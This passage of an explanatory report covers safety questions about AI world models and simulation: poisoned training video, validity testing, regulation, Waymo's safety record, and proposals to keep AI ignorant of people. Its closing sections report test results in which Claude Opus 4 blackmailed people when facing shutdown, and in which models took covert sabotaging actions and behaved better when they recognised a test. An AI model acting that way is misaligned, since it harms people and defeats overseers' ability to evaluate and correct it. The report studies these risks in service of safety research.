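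The effects are small, but they show that video can pass a check of how it looks and still worsen software trained on it. They don't show that corrupted video would make cars crash. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment called BadDreamer, in which corrupted training data taught a world model to leave a visible rider out of its predictions. If a car plans with those predictions, a missing rider is far more dangerous than a small loss of average precision, which is a reason to test for specific hazards as well as overall accuracy.

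Tran points out that an attacker who corrupts the training data doesn't need access to the finished system. Developers who buy or download generated training video therefore need to know where it came from, as they would with any car part.

### What researchers have shown on real machines

Wang and colleagues sort the evidence by whether it covers only the model's predictions or extends to the plans that rely on them, the system's actions, or people's ability to keep a deployed system safe over time. The table summarises their findings on accidental errors.

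| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Errors build up over long predictions | Measured in models and in their performance on research tasks |
| Planners favour actions that the model overrates | Measured in research tasks, but not as a cause of real accidents |
| Robots behave differently in reality than in simulation | Measured on physical robots, usually without isolating the world model's part in it |
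| A gap between prediction and reality can reveal a fault | Shown in simulation and in a controlled test with a real quadcopter |
| An out-of-date memory of a hazard leads to harm | Very little direct evidence |
| A system stays safe after repeated updates | Very little evidence, since studies mostly measure whether it keeps its skills |

In the quadcopter test, the world model detected unexpected forces because the aircraft didn't move as predicted. The researchers did not show that the aircraft could then recover in time to avoid hurting someone below.

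Real accidents are hard to trace to a world model because many other things can go wrong. In an example from the survey, a robot approaches an obstacle that it can no longer see. Its memory loses track of the obstacle, the world model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. Wang and colleagues would attribute this accident to the memory, the first part to go wrong. But investigators could work that out only if the robot had stored what it saw, remembered, predicted and did.

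There is good evidence that simulated worlds contain errors and that robots can fail when they leave simulation. There is no comparable evidence that errors in learned world models are already causing injuries. That may be reassuring, or it may only reflect how few machines depend on such models and how few of them keep the records needed to detect such injuries.

### Who checks the simulator?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a world model can cause harm without breaking existing AI rules, which mostly concern what a chatbot generates or what an agent has permission to do. The model that misjudged the wet road, for example, produced no offensive content and took no unauthorised action. They therefore propose that governments also ask about "the validity of the learned environment", meaning whether it matches reality closely enough for its intended use.

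No simulator is valid for every use. A video generator that can't simulate falling dominoes correctly may still be good for showing a client what a new hospital wing will look like. Zhang and colleagues want the strictest checks where a system comes closest to acting in the real world. They would base the rules on how people use a system rather than on its type, since one network may now draw scenes, simulate them and plan actions.

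One set of proposals for the United States would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, create shared tests. The agencies responsible for particular industries would define the conditions the tests must cover. Until those tests exist, regulators would keep requiring real-world trials. Machines would keep time-stamped records of what they perceived, inferred and did, which would give accident investigators the evidence they need.

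A city buying a self-driving shuttle can't safely stage hundreds of near-collisions with children, so it will want simulated tests. The most useful simulator is often the manufacturer's own, because it includes details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The city may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is reliable or does well only in conditions the manufacturer chose. Zhang and colleagues propose that an independent evaluator choose the conditions as well as run the tests, and that public agencies be able to inspect the simulator.

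The brief discloses that its publisher, a Stanford institute, has received money from Nvidia and Google. It also discloses Li's role at World Labs. Companies that build world models could benefit from the brief's call for public investment and its opposition to rigid regulation, though independent testing would probably cost them money.

Nobody yet has a good general method for testing validity. According to the roadmap, simulated benchmarks use simplified physics that a world model can exploit, while tests on real robots are expensive and hard to repeat because parts wear out and starting conditions vary slightly. Real tests of rare failures also take a very long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous situations, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

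A measure from Wang and colleagues could make the job more manageable. They call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a judgement that matters for safety. In simplified form, the measure is

1 if G(simulator) ≠ G(reference), and 0 otherwise

where G is a list of judgements, such as which plans are safe and which is the safest. A tester could use measurements from a real track as the reference. If the simulator draws the road in the wrong shade of grey but gives the same safe speed, the error scores 0. If it gives 84 kilometres per hour where the track gives 64, the error scores 1, however good the picture looks. The result still depends on which plans and situations the tester includes.

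### The gap in US defence rules

Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, finds a similar gap in military testing. Defense Department Manual 5000.101 governs how the department tests AI-enabled and autonomous systems before using them. According to Tran, it requires tests under hostile conditions but doesn't require anyone to check whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy. NIST's risk guide for generative AI covers some relevant problems, such as information security, but it was written mainly with language models in mind.

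Good real-world tests of the finished system may be enough for common situations, whatever simulated world the system trained in, because testers can repeat those situations many times. Such tests are less reliable for war, because nobody can stage a realistic battle thousands of times, and an enemy will try things that the testers didn't. Testers who knew that a drone had never practised with jammed sensors would know to check how it handles them.

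Becker and Rose, among others, have used combat simulators to train models. If such a simulator understates how quickly an enemy can respond, training will favour reckless plans, and those plans will look sound when tested in the same simulator. Zhang and colleagues call this danger "false readiness".

Any test before release will miss some flaws. Tran suggests that regulators may come to rely more on monitoring, recalls and legal liability after release, or on separate safety systems that can intervene. Li and colleagues describe world models that include safety limits in their planning, but a limit calculated inside a faulty world model may be faulty too. A speed limiter that measures the car's real speed avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the world model.

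### How the EU classifies these models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is likely to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A large video generator can therefore count as general-purpose AI. A model trained only to play chess or video games does not, even if its training passed the threshold, because its abilities are too narrow.

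This non-binding rule of thumb is a poor fit for world models. A video generator used only for advertisements could meet it, while V-JEPA 2, which can guide a robot arm, would not meet it at any size because it produces lists of numbers. The basic duties for general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright and training data, so a company could fulfil all of them with a model that incorrectly simulates the grip of a wet road.

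## Could training in simulation make AI safer?

There are four arguments that simulation could make AI safer. The simplest is that mistakes made in a simulation injure nobody, as when a car skids on a simulated road. The second is that an AI that has learned nothing about people, or about the real world, would be harder to turn against people. Third, Yann LeCun argues that a system that plans with a world model can obey explicit limits by design. Fourth, developers can use a simulation to find out what a system does in a dangerous situation before they release it.

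Researchers have data that bear on rehearsing dangers and on testing models. The other two arguments are still mostly proposals.

### Rehearsing rare dangers

Driving on real roads is a slow way to learn about rare events. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added about 50 million driverless miles from the end of March to the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If a hazard turns up once in 50 million miles, the fleet would have met it about once in those three months, in one place and one kind of weather. In a simulator, engineers can stage it thousands of times and vary the speed, the light and the other traffic.

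Wayve, a British self-driving company, does this with a world model built for driving. Tran reports that the model generates scenes of emergency braking and of cars suddenly cutting in, which Wayve uses to train and test its software. The world model's quality also improves predictably as Wayve adds data and computing power, but that doesn't show how many crashes the practice prevents.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model adapted from Genie 3. Because Genie learned from a huge and varied collection of video, Waymo can generate events that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a truck facing the wrong way. The model produces lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words or place other road users by hand. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, such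 as to see whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going.

In a *closed-loop* driving simulation, the other traffic reacts to the simulated car. If the car brakes during a replay of recorded traffic instead, a van behind it keeps to its recorded path and drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning, which needs actions to have realistic consequences. Waymo trains its driving software this way, with rewards and penalties, and a separate model called the Critic looks for bad driving.

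Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving software, simulator and Critic all come from one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, since an improvement to that model helps all three, but they could also inherit the same mistakes from it. Waymo says a good Critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework", but the Critic is less likely to catch a mistake that it shares with the driving software.

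Training on rare dangers in simulation can also make a system overestimate how common they are. Suppose one in 10,000 parked cars pulls out without warning on real roads, but half of them do in the simulator. Software trained there may brake for every parked car, and other drivers may hit it from behind. Developers can correct for this by giving each simulated hazard 1/5,000 of its normal weight and each harmless example about twice its normal weight. That restores the true odds but removes most of the emphasis on danger that was the reason for the training, so developers have to weigh extra caution against needless braking.

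Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driving with nobody at the wheel. It has a commercial reason to say so, because it has far more of that experience than its rivals, but the claim is consistent with what is known about errors in simulators.

### What the driving record can tell us

On its safety page, Waymo compares how often its cars crashed over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

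| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. Among crashes between vehicles, the improvement was greatest at intersections, with 96 per cent fewer injury crashes. There were 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

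The injury crash rate for human drivers is partly an estimate. Police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about three-quarters. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found a similar reduction for an earlier period, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

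Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison sets Waymo's new cars, which have many sensors, against all other traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. They think it mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If so, pedestrians would still be safer, but the comparison would be weaker evidence for the safety of the driving software.

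None of this evidence isolates the effect of simulation, because Waymo's cars also benefit from several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and years of real driving. To measure what the simulated hazards add, the company would have to train one version of the software with them and one without, then compare the two on a closed track, since it could hardly test the less prepared version on public roads.

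The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had several incidents in November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

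This was Waymo's second freeway pause in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The first was in May. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV says the November incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action.

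The DMV didn't attribute these incidents to simulation, and Waymo's crash figures don't show that simulation produced its safety record. But the incidents show that a company can know about a hazard for months without dealing with it. Waymo's February announcement included a generated scene of a flooded street. In May, CBS News reports, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo may not have been training on such scenes by then, so this isn't evidence that the training failed. After generating a hazard, which is the easy part, a developer still has to check on real roads that the car has learned to avoid it.

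### Keeping AI ignorant of people

Driving software has to know at least enough about people to avoid hitting them, but some safety researchers would like other kinds of AI to know as little about people as possible.

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean anything a system has learned about what people want, what they approve of or how they think. They worry most about losing the ability to check an AI's work. They imagine asking a very capable system to design a city's transport network. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, but a system that also knows what impresses people may produce a design that merely looks good.

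As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the experts who check them approve all the good ones. They also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones when the system knows nothing about people, but 80 per cent when it knows what experts like to see.

| | Good designs | Bad designs approved | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about people | 50% | 10% | 91% |
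| Knows what experts like | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| Knows what experts like, and designs better | 80% | 80% | 83% |

The last row addresses the objection that a system that understands passengers should design better transport for them. In this example, it would have to get about 89 per cent of its designs right before an expert's approval was as reliable as it was for the system without that knowledge. Researchers could measure how much knowledge of people improves the work compared with how much it weakens the check, but Kumar and Garrabrant offer no data on this.

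They also think that an AI's knowledge of people makes bugs more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles will fail at puzzles, but one built to satisfy human preferences may work against them. A system with a good model of human psychology could predict its supervisors' mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. And if an AI cares about human values, someone could threaten those values to control it.

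Kumar and Garrabrant say an AI trained in a virtual environment that a program generates is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on text or video that people made. Replacing text with video therefore does little to keep an AI from learning about people, since the video is full of them. Gameplay has the same drawback. SIMA 2 and ViGaL began as models trained on human writing, and Dreamer 4 imitated human players. A Go program that has only played against itself is much closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

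Evan Hubinger's proposal, *STEM AI*, applies the idea to science. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Garrabrant has since argued that this sort of inspection may be the main advantage, because it should be easier to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or people than whether a model thinking about people intends to help or manipulate them.

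Jacob Cannell's proposal, *LOVE in a simbox*, is to raise AI agents in a sealed simulation (a "simbox") of a low-technology world. The agents would know about each other but not that computers exist, so they would have no reason to suspect they were in a simulation and no knowledge of how to get out. LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment". The aim is an agent that works out what others want and helps them get it, or, where it can't tell, helps them keep their options open. Researchers would watch how the agents treated each other and keep improving the designs that produced altruistic ones.

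Cannell's agents would therefore have plenty of practice at understanding other minds, and perhaps at deceiving them, practice that Hubinger's model would lack. Cannell's proposal protects people by keeping the agents unaware that there is anyone outside the simulation to deceive.

### What ignorance costs

An AI that learns nothing from people doesn't learn their norms. If human text does give models some decency, these proposals would remove that benefit. Their proponents also accept several other drawbacks.

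The first problem is that a system that knows nothing about people is less useful. It can't teach a class, and it isn't clear how a brilliant theorem prover would lead to a better future. Hubinger points out that some scientific problems, such as protein folding, are valuable enough on their own. But STEM AI couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that would require it to think about people. Its discoveries might even make dangerous AI easier for others to build. A developer who gave up training on human writing might also fall behind competitors, even in mathematics, because the language models that have solved open mathematical problems all learned from it.

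It is also hard to keep a system ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them, and that somebody still has to describe each task precisely without relying on the system to understand what they meant. Hubinger adds that a model confined to science might design a second model without that limit.

An agent raised in a simbox might behave well partly because of things that are true only there, so its good behavior might not carry over to the real world. One reader of Cannell's proposal pointed out that the agents would have no physical location inside their world. On leaving it, they could discover that they run on a computer they can find and alter, and nothing in their training would have prepared them for this. Cannell replied that people have believed for much of history that the mind is separate from the body,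 and that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could probably cope with learning otherwise. The plan also doesn't require anyone to release the agents. Developers would use the design that had worked to train new agents in the real world.

Carrying over only the design answers the worry about a shocked agent but leaves a harder problem, because the well-behaved agents in the simulation are then evidence about how a different agent, with different experiences, will turn out. People would have to trust that the design produces kindness in both worlds.

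Nobody has built a general-purpose system this way. Game-playing programs have become superhuman without human examples, but in worlds with a few simple rules. No experiment has shown that a capable AI kept ignorant of people is safer than one that knows about them.

### Planning within limits

LeCun's argument is about how a system chooses its actions, whatever it has learned. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed an AI in which a world model predicts the results of possible actions, another part calculates how costly those results are, and the system picks the actions with the lowest cost. The designers fix part of the cost, and training can't change it. LeCun has since called such systems *objective-driven* and the fixed safety terms *guardrails*. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>H</sub> that minimise

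C(ŝ<sub>1</sub>, …, ŝ<sub>H</sub>), subject to G(ŝ<sub>t</sub>) ≤ 0 at every step t

where each ŝ is a predicted state of the world. C measures how far the plan is from completing the task, and G is above zero whenever a state breaks a limit.

LeCun thinks an objective-driven system is safer than a language model because it checks every plan against G as it acts, so no wording of a request can make it choose a plan that breaks the limit. A chatbot refuses harmful requests because training made refusals likely, and an unusual request may get round that.

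V-JEPA 2 plans with a world model but without any such limit, so the robot in the earlier example chose the hard push when the goal photograph showed a cup on its side at (9, 6). If the designers added a rule that the second number, which is related to tipping, must stay below 2, the hard push would be forbidden. The robot would have to choose the gentle push, even though the result would look much less like the photograph.

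The rule works only if the prediction is right. If the world model wrongly predicts that the hard push leads to (9, 1), the plan satisfies the rule and the cup falls over anyway. Searching through more plans makes such a failure more likely. Suppose a robot's fastest routes all pass dangerously close to a person, and the world model wrongly predicts that one in 1,000 of these routes is safe. If the robot considers 10 of them, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 1 per cent. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. The robot will then choose a route that was wrongly predicted to be safe, because it is faster than the routes that are safe.

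Designers can add a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. If the robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people and its predictions are never off by more than 20 centimetres, a limit of 70 centimetres is enough. But designers need to know how large the errors can be, and for learned world models they usually don't.

The rule also has to be the right one, and "don't harm anyone" is harder to write down than a rule about distance from a person. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that people who try to state an objective explicitly usually leave out things they care about. In a model like V-JEPA 2, even a rule about distance would need a trained detector to find people in the model's numerical representations, so the fixed guardrail would depend on a network that can make mistakes.

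Waymo already uses something similar. A separate system checks each path its driving software proposes against traffic laws and the limits of physics, and rejects those that break them. The company thinks driving software shouldn't turn pixels directly into steering without such a check. The system relies on the same idea as LeCun's design, although another network proposes the paths, and it has the same weakness. A rule against entering a closed road doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the closure, and the June recall was about that kind of failure.

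Removing forbidden moves worked in a combat simulator. LeCun makes the larger claim that a highly capable AI built this way would be safe, but this is untested. Nobody has yet shown that guardrails on a world model's predictions keep working when getting past them would strongly help the system meet its objective.

### Testing what would be too dangerous to try

Developers who reject all these designs can still use simulation for testing. They can't safely give an AI agent control of a real company's email to see whether it commits blackmail. Yang proposes world models as a cheap stage of testing before an agent is used in the real world, and describes one way to create new tests. In a project called WorldGym, researchers use image-editing software to add new objects to a picture of a robot's surroundings, then pair the edited picture with a new instruction. This gives developers a test that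 the robot can't have practised.

Simulated tests have already found serious problems in language models. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 leading models in fictional companies, gave them access to email, and let them discover that they were about to be shut down or replaced. Models from every major developer sometimes did something harmful, and some resorted to blackmail. No one was hurt in these tests, and developers have since used similar scenarios to work on the problem.

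But a test is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside one. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. Tran reports that the model blackmailed someone in 55.1 per cent of the cases it judged to be real and 6.5 per cent of those it judged to be tests. If a model recognised every test, its developers might underestimate how often it would blackmail people after release.

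These figures have several limits. Every case was a test, so the model was wrong whenever it judged one to be real. Anthropic didn't control which cases the model believed, so the causation could partly run the other way. For instance, the model may have been more likely to treat the situation as real when it was already reasoning towards blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goals, so neither figure estimates how often it would blackmail people in normal use. The experiment used only text, and the model is now several generations old.

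In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task. The rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across the tests. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning so that the model recognised the test, and more common when they altered it so that the model didn't. So part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising tests, which would make the training look more successful in the laboratory than it was.

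Longer tests are probably easier to recognise because they can contain more clues. A test of a single reply might contain one small oddity, such as an email address that looks invented, while a simulated week in an office could contain dozens. Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to a test and a real situation, and each oddity is twice as likely in a test. If the oddities are independent, detecting ten of them raises the odds of a test to about 1,000 to 1.

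Nobody has measured the effect in systems that learned from video or inside world models. Today's generated worlds offer plenty of clues that they aren't real, since objects change or move when they shouldn't. Better simulators would remove some of those clues, but agents with better world models might learn to notice the rest, as Tran fears. Recognising the simulator might not matter much for a car, because ordinary driving software has no plan to hide, but it would matter if training had rewarded the car for driving differently in simulation than on the road.

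Developers could test whether an agent acts differently in simulation by giving it a mixture of real recordings and simulated copies of the same scenes. This is possible for a robot that sorts parcels, because the real situation is harmless. It is much harder for blackmail or a battlefield, where a simulation is often the only possible test. Some developers may be tempted to make real use look like a test so that the model always behaves well, but that would work only until the model learned to tell the difference.
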